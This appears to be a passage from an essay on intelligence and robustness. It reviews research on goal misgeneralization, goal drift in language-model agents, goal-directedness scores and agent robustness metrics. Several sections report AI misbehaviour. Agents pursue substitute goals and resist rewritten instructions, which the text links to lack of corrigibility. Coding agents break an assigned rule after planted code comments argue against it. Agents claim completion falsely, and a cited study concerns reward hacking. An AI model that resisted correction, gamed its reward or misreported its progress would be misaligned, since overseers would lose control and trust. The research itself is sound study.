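Different definitions of intelligence give different verdicts on the mussel, the bee, the composer and KataGo, even though the facts about them stay the same. On Pei Wang's definition, KataGo's fixed network counts against it, because the program can't learn during a game from a strategy that has already beaten it many times. If we average over ordinary opponents, in the spirit of Legg and Hutter, the blind spot behind those losses hardly matters, because so few opponents exploit it. If we judge by the worst opponent, it matters more than anything else about the program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there is no neutral answer to how much it matters.

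Practical decisions often don't require judging whether a system is intelligent. Someone choosing a program to play against hostile opponents needs to know that it loses to rings, whatever that implies about its intelligence, but someone who wants it to comment on ordinary games can largely ignore the weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution AI sceptics against treating one bizarre failure as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, and enthusiasts against treating one excellent score, such as on an IQ test, as proof of broad ability.

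The definition may matter more in ethics, because some people think that intelligence gives a being moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish two versions of this view. On the first, intelligence or the ability to reason matters in itself, so a system might deserve moral concern even if its intelligence is unlike ours and it makes mistakes that no human would. On the second, intelligence matters only because, in familiar creatures, it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience (the capacity to have experiences) or membership in a moral community. That connection might not hold in a strange intelligence, in which case even highly robust and capable behaviour would not be enough to infer moral standing.

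## Keeping a goal and keeping the ability to reach it

When KataGo loses because of a ring of stones, its goal is still to win the game, but its ability fails. Other systems remain competent but pursue a different goal. "Goal robustness" can therefore mean two things. When conditions change, a system with *capability robustness* remains competent at pursuing some goal, while a system with *objective robustness* continues to pursue the same, intended goal.

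### Two axes instead of one

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) suggested picturing these as two separate axes. Suppose the cup robot learned its job in a kitchen where the cup was always beside the sink. One day the cup is on a shelf, a bottle of bleach is beside the sink, and a chair blocks the way.

| | Still pursues the cup | Now pursues whatever is beside the sink |
|---|---|---|
| **Still competent** | goes round the chair and brings the cup | goes round the chair and brings the bleach |
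| **No longer competent** | heads for the shelf and jams against the chair | heads for the sink and jams against the chair |

The usual measure of robustness compares success at the intended goal before and after the change. Three of these robots get the same score because none delivers the cup. But the robot that brings the bleach is more dangerous than the two that jam, and Mikulik worries that a sufficiently capable system of this kind might hinder people trying to shut it down. He concludes that more robustness is not always better, because we might prefer that some systems become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

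Mikulik admitted that he had no obvious way to measure the two axes separately. One reason, as the table shows, is that the two robots jammed against the chair may look identical to an observer.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstration that an agent can be competent without pursuing the intended objective. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. The levels varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorising a route, but in all of them the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

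The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

The goal of reaching the wall would also have fitted the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned that goal, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept running right in all 114 cases. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates how promising each situation is, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

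Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and moved right past it, so most of its successes were probably accidental.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds two checks to distinguish a failure of objective from a failure of ability. The first is whether the agent does well in levels where the intended goal and its substitute coincide, and the second is how well it achieves the substitute where the two differ. An agent that does well on both has kept its abilities.

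More varied training helps if it varies the right thing. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The same problem occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A and learned to pursue that position.

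Capability robustness has a better claim to be part of intelligence than objective robustness does. Langosco and colleagues compare their CoinRun agent, which runs past the coin, to humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we care more about things like food and love, and hardly anyone considers this a defect of intelligence. Objective robustness still matters to whoever wanted the agent to get the coin. It also affects the agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, where reward defines the goal, so an agent that runs past the coin does as badly in that level as one that dies on the way.

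### Goal drift in language models

The CoinRun agent already had the wrong objective when its training ended. An agent built from a language model usually gets its goal from written instructions and can lose that goal during a task, which researchers call *goal drift*.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news articles and emails promoting a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an order to switch. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal. A model that invests 80% this way without the pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

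When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when the instructions called profit the "one and only goal" and told them to ignore emissions completely.

In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit first, as a means, and then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. The models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they should have avoided.

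To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were continuing whatever pattern they saw, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, some of the successes are also in doubt, because a model that withstands a hundred emails may only be repeating what it did before the first one.

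Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in models from several companies, most of them released in 2025. But a model's resistance to hostile emails did little to predict whether it would resist a bad example. When these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all the takeover tests.

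Some of the other models identified the correct goal but didn't sell the stocks that conflicted with it. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but it could equally be a failure of capability, since the models had apparently identified the goal. The two kinds of failure are harder to separate here than in CoinRun, where the agent moved competently toward the wrong goal.

An agent can also give up too early without taking up a rival goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a fixed number of valid items from software repositories. Claude Code and Codex CLI completed many of the tasks with 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition with 100. The benchmark tracks failures such as duplicate submissions and claims to have finished before the count is complete. Drift remains a problem, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent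 Systems* (October 2026) describes training one agent to watch another and steer it back to its goal.

### The blue-minimizing robot

All these tests score a system against a goal that somebody assigned. It is less clear how to find out what goal, if any, the system itself has.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans the scene, and fires at any area whose blue value exceeds a threshold. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. When it is put in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it ignores the projector and keeps shooting at the hologram, with no effect. When it is fitted with a lens that inverts colours, it starts shooting at yellow things.

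| Situation | Goal: remove blue objects | Goal: shoot at whatever the camera registers as blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | succeeds | succeeds |
| Hologram | fails | succeeds |
| Inverting lens | fails | succeeds |

The robot is brittle under the first description and perfectly robust to both changes under the second, although its behavior is the same. An observer who chooses the goal afterwards can make almost any system look robust by describing whatever it did as its goal. The goal therefore has to be fixed before anyone scores robustness.

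The essay rejects both descriptions and calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". On this view, the goal of removing blue objects belonged to the robot's builders, and a more complicated goal that allowed for holograms would only fit the robot's past behaviour. Adding intelligence would not necessarily help. A robot with a module that understood projectors perfectly would still shoot at the hologram if the module had no control over the laser.

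But the same argument would imply that the thermostat never had the goal of keeping the room warm, since it too only follows a simple rule, and a candle under its sensor makes it leave the room cold. Most systems can be fooled somehow, so few would have goals by this standard. A more moderate conclusion is that the robot has the goal of removing blue objects only within a narrow class of conditions.

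Testing with more disturbances can at least rule out some candidate goals. A reader of the essay suggested that a similar robot might want to *see* less blue, in which case altering its camera would work as well as shooting. A tester could check for this goal by putting a lens cap within reach. A robot that wanted to see less blue, and could work out what the cap does, would put it on, whereas the robot in the essay would roll past it.

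A buyer who wants blue objects removed can score the robot on that task, and find that it fails with holograms, without considering the robot's own goal. That goal matters when the buyer wants to explain the failure or predict what the robot will do next.

### Ascribing a goal because it predicts

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The observer is justified in ascribing a goal to the extent that doing so predicts the system's behaviour well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a practical strategy and assumes nothing about the system's real nature.

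The AI researcher Rich Sutton applies the idea to intelligence, starting from John McCarthy's definition of it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms, so whether it has a goal depends on both the system and the observer. For example, someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, but a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires.

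Robustness is therefore part of the reason for ascribing goals. "It wants the cup" helps predict what the robot will do even when the cup has moved and the route is different, which a list of its usual movements would not. In the hologram room, by contrast, "it wants to remove blue objects" predicts behavior less accurately than a description of the program does.

Langosco and colleagues turned a version of the idea into a test. In a small grid world, they compared how well two hypotheses explained a path: that the system was trying to reach some square, or that it was a device following some fixed rule. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for a policy that reliably went to where its target used to be, and 0.0674 for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point.

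But predictions depend on beliefs as well as goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually assume an animal has familiar drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With language models, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Even the CoinRun agent might have coins as its goal but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place.

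### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made Dennett's criterion exact with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It requires a candidate goal and works as follows:

1. For every level of success that is possible at the goal, construct a model agent that reaches this level and otherwise behaves as randomly as it can. The randomness keeps the model from assuming anything except the goal and the level of competence.
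2. Find the model agent that best predicts what the real system does.
3. Subtract how well pure chance predicts it.

In symbols, for a single choice among n actions,

score = [highest average of log(probability that a model agent gives to the actual action)] − log(1/n).

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, as does the best model agent. The average natural log of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a model that picks at random, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

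The score is 0 for a goal that the system's choices cannot affect, and it is lower for easy goals. In a grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the best policy's score fell because more policies would have reached the target anyway. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using a minus sign if one wants to distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it.

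The result depends on which situations the observer has seen. Take two mice, one that always goes to the cheese and one that always goes right:

| Mouse | Candidate goal | Cheese always on the right | Cheese on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese | being on the right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes right | cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes right | being on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

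This is CoinRun with a single choice. As long as the cheese stays on the right, observers can't distinguish the mice or the goals, however long they watch, but a single disturbance is enough to do so. Observers therefore need disturbances to identify a goal, and they need to know the goal to score robustness. To avoid circularity, they can use some disturbances to identify the goal and different ones to test how robustly the system achieves it.

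The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks of measuring. If the candidate goals include goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the goal of doing exactly what the system does predicts its behavior perfectly. If the observer overlooks what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that certain variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals.

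Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might accept cream cheese. There is always a finer description of its goal that fits the same behaviour. The problem gets worse when there are other agents, because a mouse that sees another move away from the cheese can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

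They are right that no finite set of tests settles every such question, but a tester can answer this one by swapping the cheese for cream cheese. Once someone has chosen the candidate goals and the situations, the scores in the table above don't depend on opinion.

A low score can also result from lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore infers each model's abilities from subtasks, then measures how far the model uses them on the whole task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids and decoded a rough map of its position and the target from its internal activity. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. These results are some evidence that the model represented the target, but evidence that it used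 the map would require a test like the one on the Othello model.

### Final goals and the goals that serve them

Being robust at reaching one goal can require giving up another, although losing a goal has so far counted as a failure. Somebody who walks to a shop for bread, finds it closed and keeps waiting at the door is not acting intelligently. Bread is her *final goal*, what she wants for its own sake on this errand. Getting into that shop is only a *subgoal*, worth pursuing as long as it leads to bread, so she has to give it up to be robust at getting bread.

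In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Its key collecting was robust to the change, but this made it worse at opening chests.

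Observers have trouble seeing the difference before such a test. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence its final goal only through a subgoal, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the subgoal as towards the final goal. Observers can again tell the two apart by introducing a disturbance, here one that makes the subgoal useless. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze without a door, their model still reached its target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them.

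A definition of intelligence by robustness therefore favors stubborn systems if success is measured by subgoals. Stubborn systems do worse when success is measured by the final goal, across a class of perturbations in which subgoals sometimes stop helping to reach it. Whether a system succeeds also depends on the form of its goal. If a climber's only goal is to reach the summit, she fails when she turns back in a storm. If she ranks the outcomes, with the summit first, a safe return second and death last, turning back may be the best choice available.

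### Changing the final goal

If the ordering is fixed in advance, a system gets no credit for changing it. A robustness score also doesn't cover what a system should do when its goal changes, since that is not a perturbation. Menon and colleagues tested such a change by having models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewriting the original instructions to demand lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profit were the most persistent when judged by the first goal, but they failed to follow their current instructions.

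People who set a machine's goals usually want to be able to replace them, which is close to what Flint calls retargetability. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack *corrigibility*, the disposition to let people correct them. An agent that keeps its goal whatever emails it receives might also keep it when its owner tries to change it.

A harder case is an agent that abandons an instruction for seemingly good reasons. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The agents then encountered comments in the program code with arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. It showed little drift when the rule favoured security instead.

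Saebo and colleagues call this drift, and it is drift from the assigned goal. But in a related test, one of the comments was a notice that outside auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law and that the company could face major fines. A human programmer who read it and kept exporting personal data because the original instructions required it would seem obtuse rather than admirably persistent. However, anyone who can edit the code can write such a notice, so a programmer with good judgement would check with somebody before departing from those instructions.

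Whether GPT-5 mini revised its goal wisely therefore depends on what it could have found out and whom it could have asked. A drift score accounts for neither, and would be the same whether the comments were all true or all deceptive.

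## Measuring how robustly a system achieves its goals

A drift score reduces hundreds of investment decisions to one number, and a measure of robustness has to summarize many results in a similar way. Its designer must decide what to compare a disturbed result with, how to combine results, what counts as success and which disturbances to try. Each of these choices can change which of two systems ranks higher, even when no one disputes what happened in any trial.

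### Absolute and relative scores

Suppose agent A completes 90% of its tasks in ordinary conditions and 63% when something disturbs it, while agent B drops from 50% to 45%. In their tests of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues use the score

robustness = min(disturbed accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy, 1).

This gives 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, so B ranks as more robust. But under the disturbance, A still completes 18 more tasks per hundred than B.

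| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed success rate | 63% | 45% | A |
| Percentage points lost | 27 | 5 | B |
| Disturbed ÷ baseline | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |

Someone who needs the work done should choose A. The ratio is more useful to A's developers, because it shows how much they could gain by protecting the agent from disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues use ratios to measure reliability separately from ability, and they acknowledge that their way of separating the two is a subjective choice.

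The ratio of performance with a disturbance to performance without one is least informative for weak systems. An agent that completes 2% of its tasks in both conditions gets a perfect 1, and one that completes none without a disturbance has no score, because the ratio would require dividing by zero. Guessing also distorts the ratio. Suppose a disturbance reduces an agent's accuracy on questions with four options from 85% to 30%. The ratio is 0.35, but guessing alone would give 25% accuracy. The agent has kept only 5 of the 60 percentage points it had above that level, or 8%.

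The cap at 1 prevents a lucky improvement from counting as extra robustness, but it biases the score slightly downward. Suppose a disturbance has no real effect on an agent with 80% accuracy, and chance moves the disturbed result to 75% half the time and to 85% the other half. The capped ratios are 0.94 and 1, which average 0.97, so a perfectly robust agent appears slightly fragile.

### Kitano's robustness integral

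The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a more general formula, which *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* gives as

R = ∫ ψ(p) ζ(p) dp, taken over every p in P.

- P is the perturbation class, and p is one disturbance in it.
- ψ(p) is the probability of that disturbance.
- ζ(p) is how well the system keeps a particular function when p occurs.

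The integral is an average in which likely disturbances count for more. If the class is a short list, it becomes a sum.

*Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* explains that Kitano defines ζ in two parts. ζ is the system's performance relative to the undisturbed state when the system keeps at least part of its function, and zero for disturbances that destroy the function altogether. The second part is necessary because a measurement alone can be misleading. For example, an animal that can no longer control its body temperature takes on the temperature of its surroundings, so on a hot enough day a thermometer will still give a normal reading. Someone who knows that the animal has stopped regulating its temperature has to set ζ to zero despite that reading.

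Take the cup robot, which normally succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts. The table gives its results under three disturbances and their probabilities in two homes, supposing that one of the three occurs each time:

| Disturbance | Successes in 100 | ζ | Probability in a new home | Probability in an old home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 76 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Moved cup | 57 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
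| Failed motor | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

R is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.58 in the new home and 0.34 in the old one, although the robot is the same. Apart from the cap, Rabanser and colleagues' ratio is the special case of R in which the probabilities are the proportions in which the testers applied the disturbances.

Biologists seldom have an equation for ζ, so they often simulate the system under many values of p. *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks*, for example, applies Kitano's formula to simulated gene networks that evolved to oscillate or to settle into either of two states. The probability of each perturbation is harder to obtain. Reliability engineers also need to know what demands a system will face, which they call its operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents have no fixed profile, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction.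 They therefore present their scores as working measures rather than probabilities of failure.

A system can also influence the probabilities of the disturbances it meets. Ay (2020) notes in *Ingredients for robustness* that organisms reduce disturbances by shaping their surroundings, which biologists call niche construction. A cup robot might put the cup back beside the sink every evening so that it seldom has to search for one. This foresight raises the robot's score only if ψ is based on the disturbances it actually meets, rather than fixed in advance by the measurer. But a robot that happens to live in a tidy house would then score higher too.

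### Averages and worst cases

The choice between the average and the worst case separates rival definitions of intelligence, and it also affects how testers summarise a table of results. Suppose an agent attempts 10 tasks under each of 3 disturbances and fails in 3 of the 30 runs. Its mean success rate is 90% wherever the failures fall. A stricter score counts a task only if the agent completes it under every disturbance, and another takes the agent's success rate under the most harmful disturbance:

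| Where the three failures fall | Mean | Tasks completed under every disturbance | Success under the worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one task | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| On three tasks, one under each disturbance | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| On three tasks, all under the same disturbance | 90% | 70% | 70% |

If an agent fails on only one task, it may be unable to do that task at all, which its developers can check in the undisturbed runs. If it fails under only one disturbance, they know what to protect it from.

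A worst-case score can only stay the same or fall as testers add disturbances. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of failing in each run, it will complete 73% of tasks under every disturbance when there are 3, 35% when there are 10, and 4% when there are 30. Its mean success rate stays at 90%. Worst-case scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of disturbances.

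The same calculation applies when nothing disturbs the agent. If it succeeds in 90% of ordinary attempts at each task, it will complete only 59% of tasks five times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under the same conditions, with deliberate randomness turned off in the models that allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Testers therefore need to compare the worst-case score under disturbance with the worst-case score from the same number of undisturbed attempts. Otherwise they will blame the disturbances for failures that would have happened anyway.

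### Goals to reach and states to maintain

When a system's goal is to maintain a state, as a thermostat's is, engineers often measure the total performance it loses between a disturbance and its recovery. If a room set to 20 °C suddenly cools by 3 degrees and warms up steadily over 40 minutes, the loss on a graph of temperature against time is a triangle with an area of ½ × 3 × 40 = 60 degree-minutes. A room that cools by 6 degrees and recovers in 20 minutes has the same loss. Because the total doesn't distinguish these cases, researchers also record *resistance*, which depends on how far performance falls, and *recovery*, which is how fast it returns.

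The triangle doesn't suit a vehicle on a journey. *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous vehicle driving home through mountains when it finds a boulder across the road. It leaves the road and drops its empty containers to climb a steep slope. When it gets stuck in sand, it lets air out of its tyres, and then has to steer differently on hard ground. It gets home without returning to its earlier condition.

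Leaf and colleagues call an agent resilient to a disturbance δ if

P(goal reached by time t, given the starting state and δ) ≥ θ,

where θ is the lowest acceptable probability of success. Their "resilience" includes agents that never falter, so it is closer to robustness than to recovery alone. To compare two agents, they use two main figures. *Power* is the highest probability of success that an agent achieves by a deadline. *Efficiency* is

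(T − t_θ) ÷ T,

where T is the longest time allowed and t_θ is the time the agent needs to reach the probability θ. An agent that never reaches θ gets an efficiency of 0.

They apply these figures to a simulated robot in a maze, which moves one square per step and has a ten-slot memory. Roadblocks may close the direct route to exit 1, or exit 2 itself, and a door may open onto another way out. One version of the robot plans the shortest path and replans when it hits a roadblock. The other uses Trémaux's method, a nineteenth-century procedure for exploring a maze while remembering which junctions one has tried. Three possible changes make eight combinations, and in seven of them there is a way out:

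| Situation | Combinations | Planner | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 2 open | 4 | gets out | out in 10 steps |
| Exit 2 blocked, route to exit 1 open | 2 | gets out | out in 25 steps |
| Both routes blocked, door open | 1 | never gets out | out in 31 steps |

If the seven combinations are equally likely, the explorer's power is 57% at step 10, 86% at step 25 and 100% at step 31. The planner's power never exceeds 86%, but it is faster on average, and Leaf and colleagues find it more efficient for any θ below about 0.85. The planner is therefore the better choice for somebody who needs an 80% chance of escape, but only the explorer can provide a 90% chance. With a limit of 49 steps, the explorer's worst-case efficiency is (49 − 31) ÷ 49, or 37%, and the planner's is 0.

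Leaf and colleagues leave out the eighth combination, in which no robot could escape. A single impossible trial reduces every system's worst-case score to 0, so including this one would lower the explorer's worst-case power from 100% to 0, the same as the planner's, and the measure would no longer distinguish them.

Their method can also handle goals of maintaining a state, if someone restates them as pass-or-fail goals. For example, "operate as long as possible" must be changed to something like "operate for at least ten hours". But a machine that stops one minute early then counts as a failure, just like one that never starts.

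Scores that penalise long routes can understate a system's robustness if the tester doesn't update the shortest path after a perturbation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, gives a common measure for navigation. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres until a cupboard falls across it, after which the best available route is 20 metres. A robot that takes this route scores 1 if the tester uses the new shortest path, but only 0.5 if the tester still uses the old one, even though the robot could not have done better.

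### Fifteen AI agents under disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues built agents from 15 language models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. From GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, they took 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers by looking up and changing bookings. Of its 50 airline tasks, they used only 26, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They then disturbed the agents in three ways:

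| Test | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Some calls to tools timed out or returned errors | Most models scored close to 1 |
| Environment | Data fields had new names, and dates and times had new formats | Most models scored close to 1 |
| Prompt | GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations | Scores varied widely between models |

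When the wording of a request changed, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, which limits the harm of a misreading. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can run an entirely different web search and make the misunderstanding worse at every step.

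Robustness rose with capability, though not uniformly. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones. Robustness on GAIA also improved noticeably across model generations, while most other measures of reliability barely changed. The latest leading models showed only modest gains in prompt robustness. The fault and environment tests are of little use for judging the trend because most models already scored near the maximum.

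The researchers argue that capability and reliability should be measured separately, because a capable model is certain to be reliable only at perfect accuracy, and current models are far from that. Even perfect accuracy doesn't establish robustness if it was measured only on undisturbed tasks. The planner in the maze, for example, always gets out when nobody alters the maze, but that doesn't show it would get out if someone did.

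### Whether a disturbance does what its name suggests

Surprisingly, agents cope well with broken tools but stumble over a rephrased question. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but in their published pseudocode the software around the tool then retries the call up to three times. The retries have success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%. Only about 2% of calls therefore end in a fault that the agent has to deal with, and an agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering at least one.

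A rewording can also change the task. One of Rabanser and colleagues' sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning and would make an agent look more robust than it is. In another example, a customer has three checked bags in the original but "three total" in the new version, so an agent can no longer be sure that the airline should check them. This change would make an agent look more brittle than it is, though it comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results.

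The categories also overlap. On GAIA, the environment test changed the format of dates in the question and added "please" and "thank you". A model could therefore lose points for the same weakness in two tests that are meant to measure different things.

Testers can catch some of these problems by asking people to attempt the disturbed tasks and checking that the original answers are still correct. Unlike these problems, errors in the answer key also affect the baseline. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 correct ones, every agent was more accurate on the correct ones, but robustness did not reliably improve. One would expect this if bad answer keys lower the disturbed and undisturbed results by similar proportions.

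### One model with two scores

A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to a test and controls what it can see and do. Suppose a model scores 57% on a set of unfamiliar games with a harness that works with any company's models. It scores 95% on the same games with a harness from its developer, which gives it a better record of its earlier moves.

The 38-point gap is not a clean measure of robustness. In a perturbation test, the system stays the same apart from a change that the tester chose. If the system is the model together with its harness, the two scores belong to different systems. If it is the model alone, the harness is part of its surroundings and the gap does measure how much the model depends on them, but it is still unclear which harness is the normal condition. The capped ratio is 0.60 if the developer's harness is the baseline, and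 a perfect 1 if the general-purpose harness is.

A cleaner test would keep the harness fixed and perturb the games, for instance by changing colours that don't affect play. A tester could then remove the harness's features one at a time to study how much performance depends on them.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes testing how a model performs when its *scaffolds* are intact, damaged and removed. Scaffolds are the outside support a model uses, such as tools, databases and stored context. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical cases, a system's score for recalling facts is 80% with full support, 45% with damaged support and 20% with none. In another, the scores are 80%, 70% and 65%. Reynolds says the support in the first case replaces the ability, while in the second it compensates for limits in a real one. One warning sign of replacement is a drop of more than 30 points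 when the support is damaged.

The gap between the two harnesses exceeds 30 points, but Reynolds's rule doesn't apply, because the general-purpose harness is a different design rather than a damaged copy of the other one. Reynolds would also give systems credit only for what they can do with reduced support. That makes sense if the support often breaks. If a model always comes with a dependable harness, its users have little reason to care how it performs without one, though they should know that the score measures the model and harness together.

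### Scoring the stability of an ability profile

Reynolds's main proposal concerns broad tests of artificial general intelligence, such as the one proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. That test scores AI systems in ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and speed. Reynolds objects that a single round of tests can't distinguish a lasting ability from one that collapses after a delay or under stress. Reynolds sees general intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that hold it together when something disturbs it. This is a version of the constitutive thesis, since it makes stability part of intelligence itself.

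To measure stability, the tester records the ten scores in ordinary conditions and again under each disturbance, such as a delay of several days, the removal of tools or a change of wording. The *profile stability index* is

(1 + r) ÷ 2,

where r is the average correlation between the ordinary and the disturbed scores. (Correlations don't average well directly, so Reynolds first puts them on a different scale and then converts the average back.) The index is 1 if the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same and 0.5 if the new pattern has no relation to the old one. A correlation ignores a general decline, so Reynolds adds a second figure, the ratio of the average disturbed score to the average ordinary score, capped at 1.

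Two small examples with four areas show why the second figure is necessary, and why even the pair can mislead:

| Ordinary scores | Disturbed scores | Profile stability | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 70, 85 | 40, 37.5, 35, 42.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80, 81, 79, 80 | 80, 79, 81, 80 | 0 | 1 |

In the upper row, every ability has halved but the profile looks perfectly stable. In the lower row, no score has changed by more than two points, which could easily be chance, but the index is at its minimum because the differences between scores have reversed. Reynolds interprets a low index with a high ratio as chaotic reorganisation, but in a system that is about equally good at everything, this pattern may be only noise. The index is therefore least trustworthy for an even profile, which one might hope to find in a generally intelligent system.

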